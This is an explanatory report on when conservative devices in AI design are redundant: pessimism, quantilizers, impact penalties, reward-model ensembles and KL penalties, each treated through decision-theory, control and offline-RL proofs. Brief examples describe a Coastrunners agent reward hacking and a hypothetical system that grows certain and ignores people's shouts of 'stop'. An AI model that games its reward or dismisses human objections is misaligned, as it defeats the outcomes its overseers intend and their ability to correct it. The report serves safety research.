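# When deliberate conservatism is redundant in safe AI design

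## Four ways to make an AI system cautious, and what "redundant" means

Conservatism in AI design is any deliberate change to an objective or decision rule that favours familiar, low-impact or well-understood actions over those with the highest estimated value. Designers use it because what a system maximises is rarely exactly what they care about. The data behind an estimate may be thin, the reward may measure the wrong thing, or a high-scoring plan may do damage that the score leaves out. But a system that passes over the action with the highest estimate will sometimes pass over the best action. In some problems, the data, the objective or the method of choosing already rules out the error that the designer fears. The conservative change is then redundant, meaning that removing it does not worsen a stated measure of performance or safety.

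### Vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Most research on the question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The system observes a state (such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs), selects an action (such as a motor command or a treatment), receives a reward and moves to a new state (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or, if the policy is random, to a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Nobody knows this value exactly, so the system estimates it from data. Greedy choice means acting on these estimates with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

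The smallest problem of this kind is the bandit, which has one state and several actions, each giving a noisy reward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, treat a language model in nearly the same way, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action.

A system that learns by trial and error will try bad actions, which is harmless in a simulator but may do great harm in a hospital. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) avoids these trials by learning a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the settings where real people are part of the environment and an accurate simulator is hard to build. But an offline system cannot test a promising action before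 committing to it, so its performance depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the logged data include the situations and actions that a given policy would produce. A log of cautious prescriptions, for example, gives poor coverage of bolder treatment.

For many tasks, no instrument measures the reward. Chatbot developers instead ask people which of two responses they prefer, and use the answers to train a reward model that scores responses. They then train the chatbot to get higher scores. Designers compare the new policy with a reference policy, or keep it close to one. The reference policy is a trusted starting behaviour, usually that of the chatbot before this training.

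A single reward model gives a score but no measure of how reliable that score is. An ensemble is several models trained on the same task, and designers treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the main way to measure the uncertainty of reward models. In the simplest ensembles, the models differ only in the random seed used for training.

The proxy reward is the score a system optimises, and the true reward is the outcome the designer wants. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the true reward as U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward the designer supplied and I is everything the designer left implicit. The proxy and true rewards can differ greatly. In an example the paper cites, a system trained to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximised its score by travelling in a small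 circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and did not complete the race. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

### Four devices

Pessimism subtracts a penalty for statistical uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. In the form that Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) give in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, the system picks the action a that maximises

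estimated reward(a) − α · uncertainty(a),

where α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For bandits, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the penalty √(2 log(4A/δ) / N), with A the number of actions, N the number of times the log contains the action in question, and δ the probability of failure that the designer will accept. Suppose there are two actions, δ is 0.05, and the log contains 999 trials of one action and a single trial of the other. The penalties come to about 0.10 and 3.19. If the much-tried action has averaged 1.0 and the single trial of the other happened to pay 1.5, greedy choice takes the action tried once. Pessimism compares 0.9 with −1.7 and stays with the familiar one. Systems that can still experiment often do the opposite and add the same quantity as a bonus, because an uncertain action is then worth trying for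 what it teaches.

A quantilizer gives up maximising altogether. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution D by estimated value and samples at random from the top fraction q:

probability of a = D(a)/q if a lies in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise,

with a small adjustment for an action that straddles the boundary. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. The distribution D might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. With q = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser confined to actions that D includes. Suppose D spreads its probability evenly over a thousand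 plans, and one of them is a disaster that happens to have the highest score. A maximiser picks that plan every time; a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it once in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, and adds that where a trusted distribution is to come from remains an open question.

An impact penalty leaves the choice to a maximiser but charges for change:

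reward − λ · d(resulting state, baseline state).

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, the baseline is the state that would have followed from, for example, doing nothing, and d measures how far the resulting state differs from that baseline. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a system that must build a house for a homeless family and ought not to tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. A designer could add a penalty for that particular act but could not list every such act in advance, so a general measure of impact is needed. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, groups several proposals together as differences in attainable value, because they compare what an agent could still achieve or reach from the resulting state with what it could have achieved or reached from the baseline.

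The last device is the uncertainty-averse reward model, a learned judge whose score falls where its estimate is uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) writes it, for an ensemble, as

mean of the members' scores − λ · variance of the members' scores.

Suppose five reward models score one response 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and another 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The means are 0.7 and 0.8, so a plain average prefers the second response, on which the models disagree more. Subtracting λ times the variance penalizes that disagreement. At λ = 2 the scores become 0.692 and 0.616, so the first response wins. At λ = 1 they are 0.696 and 0.708, so the second still wins. A stricter variant uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which is 0.6 for the first response and 0.2 for the second. Averaging alone is not conservative because, as *Reward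 Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out, one member that badly overrates a response can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit.

### The KL-penalised objective

Language-model training commonly includes another restraint, which charges the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the policy π maximises

expected reward − KL(π ‖ π₀)/η,

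where π₀ is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence for a given prompt, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π₀ give to a response, and average it over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would seldom give. The number η (eta) is the inverse strength of the penalty, so a small η holds the policy close to the reference and a large η lets it move away.

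If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, a new policy that always gives it has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, no gain in reward could outweigh the penalty of 4.6 at η = 1. At η = 10 the penalty falls to 0.46, so a gain above 0.46 would outweigh it.

The KL penalty is itself a conservative device, since it favours familiar behaviour. Pessimism is meant to stop a system from staking everything on an action it has barely tried. Under a KL penalty, the best policy never stakes everything on one action, because it keeps some probability on every response the reference policy might give. Wu and colleagues found that plain estimates can suffice, and they attribute this result to that property. Greedy choice here means maximising the whole penalised objective with plain estimates in place of the unknown reward, so the resulting policy is still random.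 Yet designers often combine several restraints. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several methods that subtract an ensemble's disagreement from the reward in addition to the KL penalty. Whether the extra term adds any benefit is one of the more practical questions about redundancy.

### Which error each device is for

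Taylor and colleagues divide alignment research into value specification, the attempt to write down the right objective, and error tolerance, the attempt to build systems that behave acceptably when the objective is somewhat wrong. Methods for making a system conservative mostly contribute to error tolerance, but they differ in which errors they tolerate.

Pessimism guards against errors caused by too little data. Its penalty shrinks as trials accumulate and nearly disappears once the log contains enough trials of every action. This is appropriate if sampling noise is the only problem. But if the log records the wrong reward, pessimism does not help, because more data only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

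Quantilizers and uncertainty-averse reward models both guard against a wrong reward. An ensemble of reward models can flag an error only where its members disagree, so it helps with mistakes caused by too few human judgements but misses any mistake that all the members share. A quantilizer needs no signal that the reward is wrong, but it relies on the trusted distribution seldom doing harm. In that case, MIRI reports, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the distribution itself. The KL penalty relies on the reference policy in a similar way, and can help both when data is scarce and when the judge is faulty.

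Impact penalties address side effects that the reward omits. This is a special case of a wrong reward, in which the terms the reward does include are accurate. For example, a reward for building a house might score the house correctly but contain no term for effects on the neighbours. Neither more data about houses nor a second model trained on the same data would supply that term.

These differences matter when one safeguard seems to make another unnecessary. Ample coverage may replace pessimism, but it does nothing for the neighbours.

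### What counts as redundant

In the simplest case, a device is redundant because it never changes the chosen action. If a bandit's log contains every action equally often, the penalty of Chen and colleagues is the same for every action, so subtracting it from the estimates doesn't change their ranking. The ensemble penalty at λ = 1 didn't change the choice between the two responses above. If that were true of every choice the system faced, a designer could delete the penalty without changing the system's behaviour.

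A weaker form of redundancy occurs when the device changes the action but improves no guarantee. Two rules may choose differently from the same log, and each may do better on some problems, while the best provable bounds on their losses are of the same order. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case for bandits, where optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules are all optimal by one standard worst-case criterion. A designer may still prefer the pessimistic rule for other reasons.

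Other devices make the outcome worse. Pessimism does so whenever the best action rarely appears in the log and the estimate for it was right. Impact penalties can do so too. Taylor and colleagues note that a system might lower its measured impact by building the house and then keeping the occupant out, because an occupant would go on to change many things. In such cases, the designer gains by removing the device, or at least replacing it.

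These verdicts depend on the purpose, and three purposes recur in the literature. One is average return, the average reward a policy earns across the problems or trials it is likely to meet. On this measure, a rare loss counts only in proportion to its probability, and the case for greedy choice is strongest. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows, for instance, that greedy choice does at least as well as pessimism when performance is averaged over a prior distribution of possible problems.

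Another purpose is to provide a worst-case guarantee, which has to hold for every problem in some class. In the usual form, which Steier surveys, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. A hospital that wants to know whether a policy learned from its records improves on current practice needs this kind of guarantee, because it faces one problem and cannot average over the others.

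The remaining purpose is to avoid rare or irreversible harm, which neither of the other measures captures. A policy that earns 1 on 9,999 days and loses 1,000 on the next averages about 0.90 a day, which beats a steady 0.80. But if the loss is a death or a market crash, few people would accept that trade. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 isn't enough either, because it permits failure one time in twenty and doesn't limit how bad the failure may be. Taylor and colleagues have a much stricter standard in mind for safety-critical systems, which is that the system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. A method that is redundant for average return may still be the only one that avoids this kind of harm.

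This report covers proofs first, then controlled experiments, then large-scale training. Proofs show exactly when a device is unnecessary, but only for systems that satisfy their assumptions. Experiments test whether the conclusions still hold in systems that satisfy those assumptions only roughly. The most important experiments are ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and keep the rest fixed. Large-scale training of language models is closest to the systems people use, but developers tend to change several things at once.

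## Proofs about expected value: when a correct probability model already supplies the caution

The oldest proofs that a conservative measure can be unnecessary come from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. They make the strong assumption that the designer has correct probabilities for everything the system doesn't know. A system that maximises expected value under those probabilities achieves at least as much value on average as any other system with the same information. Adding a penalty cannot raise that average and may lower it. The proofs are short, and most of the disagreement is about the assumption of correct probabilities.

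### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest of several noisy estimates tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. An option usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on their result, quotes a textbook example in which every option is truly worth 0 and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. With three options the highest estimate averages about 0.85, and with thirty it averages about 2. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after fixing an error in their simulation.

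Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that someone can make the best decision available and still expect too much from it. Suppose the true values of ten options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest estimate averages about 2.18, but the option with that estimate is worth only about 1.09 on average.

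Smith and Winkler's remedy begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimates come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates to give a posterior distribution, and the designer ranks the options by its mean. For a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate whose error has variance s²,

posterior mean = m + (estimate − m) · τ²/(τ² + s²).

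In the example with ten options, the last factor is 1/2, which reduces the estimate of 2.18 to 1.09, the chosen option's true value on average. The posterior mean is the average true value over all the cases in which the designer would have seen exactly these estimates. The choice depends only on the estimates, so it is the same in all of those cases, and selection doesn't bring the bias back.

If every estimate is equally noisy and every option has the same prior, the formula shrinks all the estimates by the same factor. Their order stays the same, so shrinkage never changes which option looks best, only how much value the designer should expect from it. Knowing that value can still be useful. For example, if going ahead with any of the ten options costs 1.5, an option with an expected value of 1.09 isn't worth buying.

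When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can reverse their order. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, with errors of $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, and choosing the action with the highest raw estimate picks a bad one roughly nine times in ten. Suppose the designer has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $20 for all ten actions. An estimate of $96 with the larger error then shrinks to $3.70, while an estimate of $12 with the smaller error shrinks only to $11.90. The system chooses the well-understood action, as a pessimistic system would, but without an added penalty for uncertainty.

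Unlike pessimism, which lowers every uncertain estimate, shrinkage pulls estimates towards the prior mean, so it would raise an estimate of −$96 to −$3.70. A designer who shrinks the estimates and then subtracts a penalty for their noise counts the noise twice. For average return, the penalty is redundant at best, so some Bayesian methods for offline RL leave it out.

### Certainty equivalence in control

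In control problems, the best system can ignore one kind of uncertainty. *Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the best forecast were sure to come true. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, traces the principle to Simon (1956) and Theil (1958). *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists conditions under which it holds: the system is linear, the policymaker knows its structure, the objective is quadratic, and the only uncertainty comes from random shocks that average zero.

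The one-dimensional case shows why. Let the state be x, the action u and the next state ax + bu + w, where w is a random shock with mean zero. The designer wants to keep the state near zero, so the cost is its square. The expected cost is

E[(ax + bu + w)²] = (ax + bu)² + Var(w).

The variance of the shock adds the same amount to the expected loss of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The same holds over many steps because the expected future loss is also a quadratic function of the state plus a constant. Larger shocks make the outcome worse, but a designer gains nothing by making the controller gentler in response to them.

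In practice, the designer has to estimate a and b from data. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied what happens when the designer simply treats the estimates as true. They compared the resulting controller with an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which allows for errors in the model. If the estimates are within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the extra cost compared with the best controller is at most

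C₂ε² for the plug-in controller, and C₁ε for the robust one,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the system. The square appears because cost is flat near its minimum, so a small mistake in the controller has a much smaller effect on cost. Estimation error typically falls in proportion to 1/√N with N samples. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the plug-in bound by a factor of a hundred, and the robust bound by a factor of ten.

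In a simple linear system, a small estimation error adds little cost, but a large one can make the system unstable. Suppose the next state is ax + u + w, where x is the current state, u is the action, w is random noise, and only a is unknown. The cost is the squared state, and actions add no cost. The plug-in controller sets u = −âx, where â is the estimate of a, so the next state is ex + w with e = a − â. When |e| < 1, the long-run average cost is Var(w)/(1 − e²). An error of 0.1 raises the cost by about 1%, and an error of 0.5 raises it by 33%. At an error of 1, the state drifts ever further from zero and the cost grows without limit.

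Mania and colleagues stress this condition. The plug-in controller needs much more accurate estimates than the robust one before its stability can be guaranteed, and they conclude that robustness is important when the error is moderate. They also explain why a second design by Dean and colleagues, which guarantees only stability, produces the plug-in controller once the estimation error is small enough. At that point the stability constraint no longer affects the solution. The safeguard is then redundant in the simplest sense, because removing it would not change any action. But keeping it does no harm, and it still constrains the controller when the estimates are poor.

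Later work supports both halves of this conclusion. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) proves that, for systems that learn while they operate, plug-in control with some random exploration achieves the best possible growth rate for total loss, which is √T over T steps. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues found that designing for good average performance over a range of plausible models matches the plug-in controller's optimal rate. Robust control did better when data were scarce, because it could stabilise a system from coarse estimates.

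### When the effect of the action is uncertain

Random shocks hit the system whatever it does. If the designer is unsure how strongly the action itself works, a larger action brings more uncertainty, and the best action becomes smaller. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this problem for economic policymakers. Let x be the deviation from a target and bu the effect of action u, where b has mean b̄ and variance σ². The expected cost is

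E[(x + bu)²] = x² + 2b̄xu + (b̄² + σ²)u²,

and the action that minimises it is

u = −b̄x/(b̄² + σ²).

With b̄ = 1 and no uncertainty, the policymaker should cancel the whole deviation. With σ² = 0.5, the best action is two-thirds as large. The reduction comes entirely from σ²u², the extra variance that the action creates, since the objective contains no separate penalty for acting.

This caution reduces the expected cost from 0.5x², the result of cancelling the whole deviation, to 0.33x². If a designer then added a penalty of 0.5u² to be safe, the action would shrink to half the deviation and the expected cost would rise to 0.375x². The penalty would make the system worse by the designer's own measure. The formula also agrees with the results on plug-in control, because the correction shrinks as estimates improve. At σ² = 0.01, ignoring the uncertainty adds only about 0.0001x² to the expected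 cost.

Central bankers took up Brainard's result as a general rule. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports the economist Alan Blinder's advice to work out the right response ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result isn't robust. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) cites a counterexample from Söderström (2002), who showed that a central bank should respond more strongly if it doesn't know how long inflation shocks persist. Any inflation it leaves in place might persist, so removing more of it now reduces the risk. A correct model would call for a smaller action in Brainard's case and a larger one in Söderström's, whereas a fixed penalty on large actions would push toward smaller actions in both.

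### When the reward is uncertain

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about what the designer wants. Under Goodhart's law, as usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that maximising a doubtful proxy can still be the right thing to do. In the central example, a robot moves along a row of squares. One possible reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the left reward a probability of 50.1% and cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

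Staking everything on a difference of 0.2 percentage points may seem reckless, but it gives the robot a higher expected reward than alternating between the squares, which wastes turns crossing the middle. Even someone who cared only about the right square would accept the robot's rule before finding out which reward was more probable, because an even chance of the full reward is better than a guaranteed share of less than half. Armstrong concludes that people who object to such behaviour in an AI system usually know something about their values that the example leaves out.

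Designers often know that returns diminish. If each further turn on a square earns slightly less reward than the last, Armstrong's robot keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities. In a different version, where the reward is the square root of the fraction of time spent on a square and moving is free, the robot should spend 50.2% of its time on the left instead of 100%. So a system that knows its designers value both friendship and fun, each with diminishing returns, needs no extra rule against sacrificing one for the other.

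The robot may also choose a compromise if the possible rewards overlap. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. Its expected reward is about 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot settles there. If the rewards are antagonistic, maximising expected value can instead lead the robot to an extreme option. A square that gives 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right has an expected reward of about 0.70, so the robot chooses it even though it does harm if the right reward is the true one.

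Armstrong closes with four conditions under which designers shouldn't worry unduly about Goodhart effects:

- The system maximises the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards, not just the likeliest one.
- The ideal reward is among the possibilities, and the method does not give it an unfairly low probability.
- The rewards are on comparable scales, so that one cannot dominate merely because its numbers are large or easy to increase.
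- The rewards include any diminishing returns.

Armstrong thinks the condition about the ideal reward is the hardest to ensure. Simple proxies tend to leave out important features of what people want, and a learning method that favours simplicity will give those proxies too much weight. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that the argument covers only systems that can't learn more about the true reward. If a system can learn more, settling on a proxy is almost always worse than doing so.

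### When the probabilities are wrong

All these results depend on the probabilities, and a mistake in the prior can remove the caution without warning. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that a prior flatter than the true distribution leaves part of the optimizer's curse in place. In the example with ten options, a designer who assumed a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 would expect 1.74 from the best option but still get 1.09. When the noise is unequal, the system can also choose the wrong option. If the prior in Arbital's example had a standard deviation of $200 instead of $20, the estimate of $96 would shrink only to $77, and the system would take the bad action.

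Arbital argues that such flaws become more dangerous as the system searches more widely, because a large search is likely to find the options the flaw favours most. But if the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the option with the highest proxy value remains the best strategy. Errors with heavier tails can behave very differently. *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best actions often lie far from those for which designers have good data, so the system has to rely mostly on its prior there.

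Omitting a hypothesis is a harder problem than misjudging its probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate, provided that its prior probability was positive. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) argues that designers can't rely on having included the truth, because the world is much more complicated than any model a system inside it can hold. If the truth is missing, the system's beliefs may never settle. Demski suggests checking estimates against their past record and correcting any consistent bias, but this wouldn't help with extreme cases that the system has rarely met.

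Including the true reward in the model may not be enough to protect it. If the true reward has a probability of 0.3 and all the other possible rewards agree with each other, a plan that scores 1 on those and 0 on the true reward has an expected value of 0.7. That beats a compromise that scores 0.6 on everything. Demski argues that a true reward with a weight below one half may therefore get no consideration. Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential would take the true reward to −5 instead of 0, the plan's expected value would be −0.8 and the system would reject it. This reply works only if the designer has included the steep loss in the model.

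More learning can also remove caution the designer was counting on. In an example from Arbital, designers give a system a faulty definition of human values that refers to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it is unsure what the definition implies and pays attention when people object. Later it scans a brain and works out that, under the definition, it should give people heroin. It is now certain, so it no longer treats their shouts of "stop" as evidence. This happens even though its probabilities about what the definition implies are correct throughout, because the error is in the definition itself.

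Sometimes the designer can't state a probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that keep a set of possible evaluations and judge each policy by the worst of them. Suppose a plan pays 1 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails, and the designer knows only that the chance of failure is between 1% and 30%. The plan's expected value is then between −0.8 and 0.94. A Bayesian who settled on 10% would value the plan at 0.4 and prefer it to a safe payment of 0.2. An agent that judges by the worst case would take the safe payment.

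### A worst-case agent

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) worked out what a general agent of this worst-case kind could guarantee. Their agent has a posterior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. With β close to 1, the agent can reject a plan because even an improbable model predicts low reward for it.

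An agent like this will rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It hands control to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

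The safety guarantee covers any event E that has never happened and belongs to a class the agent's models can represent. The designer doesn't need to describe E or even think of it. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can favor the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or calls the mentor.

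An expected-value maximiser would treat the same model differently. Suppose the model has a probability of 0.1%, and a new plan that causes E yields a reward of 0.9 if the model is false and zero if it is true. A familiar plan yields 0.8. The maximiser chooses the new plan because its expected value is about 0.899. Cohen and Hutter's agent refuses the new plan if β is 0.9995, but might accept it if β is 0.95, because the model can then fall outside the set. If zero reward correctly described the harm, refusing would only reduce the average reward. Refusing makes sense to a designer who thinks the harm could be far worse than any reward value can represent, or who doesn't trust the 0.1% estimate.

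The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ, and the product c_E · w(μ) is the prior probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If that prior is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could improve the odds, because the posterior at the end of it would serve as a better prior.

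Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. It can even do better. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the safety theorem covers good events as well as catastrophes, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make an unprecedented beneficial breakthrough unless the mentor makes it first. The protection also depends on the mentor not causing the catastrophe.

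The other drawbacks are practical. Nobody can compute the agent's policy except for very simple sets of models, and the performance results give no bound for any finite time. Worst-case choice keeps the agent from overlooking a true warning that has too little weight to affect an average. However, the true world must still be among the models, so the method does not solve the problem of an omitted hypothesis.

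Later work still uses a mentor but tries to reduce these drawbacks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a system with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a learned imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator can't entirely rule out strange actions, so the system can exploit them. A pessimistic imitator prevents this by sometimes refusing to act. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and that its optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. A version that a computer could run is still future work.

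## Proofs about learning from logged data: when data coverage makes pessimism unnecessary

An offline learner often has neither a reliable prior nor a mentor to ask for help. It must then judge each action by its logged results, and an action with few logged results can look good by luck. Whether the learner needs pessimism to guard against this depends on what the log covers and which mistakes the designer wants to rule out.

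### Two actions and an uneven log

Xiao and colleagues study a bandit whose log holds nᵢ rewards for action i. The true values lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in each reward is no more spread out than a standard normal distribution. They compare rules that choose the action with the highest

μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where μ̂ᵢ is the average logged reward of action i. Greedy choice sets α to 0. Pessimism sets it to −β and optimism to +β, where β = √(2 log(k/δ)) for k actions and a failure probability of δ.

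Suppose the log contains 400 trials of action A and 4 of action B. With k = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is about 2.72, which gives these scores:

| Action | Trials | Average (greedy score) | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 2.11 |

Pessimism picks A, while greedy choice and optimism pick B. If the same 404 trials are split evenly and the averages stay the same, each action gets a penalty of 0.19, the penalties cancel, and all three rules pick B. An uneven split can also be enough. If A keeps its 400 trials, pessimism switches to B once B has 91 trials, with its average unchanged.

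With only four trials of B, neither greedy choice nor pessimism is clearly better. Suppose A is truly worth 0.60 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If B is truly worth 0.45, greedy choice picks it about 38% of the time, for an average loss of 0.057. Pessimism almost never picks B, so its average loss is below 0.001. If B is truly worth 0.75, greedy choice misses it 38% of the time and again loses 0.057 on average, while pessimism misses it 98% of the time and loses 0.148. If both cases are equally likely, greedy choice has the lower average loss, 0.057 compared with 0.074 for pessimism.

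A different prior can favour A without any penalty. If the designer expects both actions to be worth about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, Bayes' rule shrinks the two averages to 0.59 for A and 0.53 for B. The argument that pessimism is redundant for average return therefore applies to posterior means. A penalty can still improve on ranking actions by their raw averages when the log is very uneven.

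### The same worst case for every rule

For a worst-case guarantee, the measure is regret, the expected gap between the value of the best action and the value of the chosen one. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each action and ask how large the regret can be over all problems with those counts. Whatever rule the designer uses, some problem gives a regret of at least

c/√n_min,

where n_min is the count of the least-tried action and c is a constant. (The bound is slightly higher when several actions have few trials.) The data cannot settle the value of an action more finely than about 1/√n. If the least-tried action might be slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, any rule will do badly in one of the two cases.

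They then prove that every rule with α between −β and β has a regret of at most

12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min),

with δ set by a formula that depends on n_min. The two bounds differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic choice are therefore all minimax optimal up to that factor, which means that no rule has a substantially better worst case. On this criterion pessimism is redundant, but the criterion is a weak one. With four trials of B, the upper bound is above 1, the largest loss possible, so all three rules share a guarantee that promises nothing.

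Bounds that depend on the particular problem separate the rules. Number the actions from best to worst and let Δᵢ be the amount by which action i falls short of the best. Apart from a small added term δ, the regret is at most

- Δᵢ + 2β/√nᵢ for pessimism,
- Δᵢ + β/√nᵢ + the largest β/√nⱼ among actions j worse than i, for greedy choice,
- Δᵢ + the largest 2β/√nⱼ among actions j worse than i, for optimism.

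Each bound holds for every i, so the designer can use whichever i makes it smallest. Pessimism does well if the log contains many trials of one good action, while optimism does well if the log contains many trials of every bad action, even if it has few trials of the good ones. The greedy bound is small only if the log contains many trials of a good action and of every action worse than it, and in that case the other two rules also do well.

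Few real logs consist mainly of bad actions, but Xiao and colleagues favour pessimism even when the logged actions are an arbitrary selection. If five of ten actions, picked at random, have very many trials and the others have one each, the upper bound on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. A similar argument favours pessimism over greedy choice. Because upper bounds can be loose, they also simulated the actual regret. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best on half the problems. As the number of actions grew, pessimism soon did best on almost all of them.

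Even so, no rule is best on every problem. The proof uses two problems with the same two actions, where the first action is better in the first problem and the second action is better in the second. A rule biased towards the first action almost never errs on the first problem, and a rule with the opposite bias almost never errs on the second. As the log grows, the ratio of any single rule's regret to that of the better-suited biased rule rises without limit on at least one of the problems. An unbiased rule's regret also shrinks exponentially in both problems, so its loss can be negligible even when this ratio is enormous.

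Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion under which pessimism does better. They divide the regret on each problem by the error that a good estimator would make in estimating the best action's value if that action were known. This ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size for the pessimistic rule, but it can exceed any such limit for greedy and optimistic choice.

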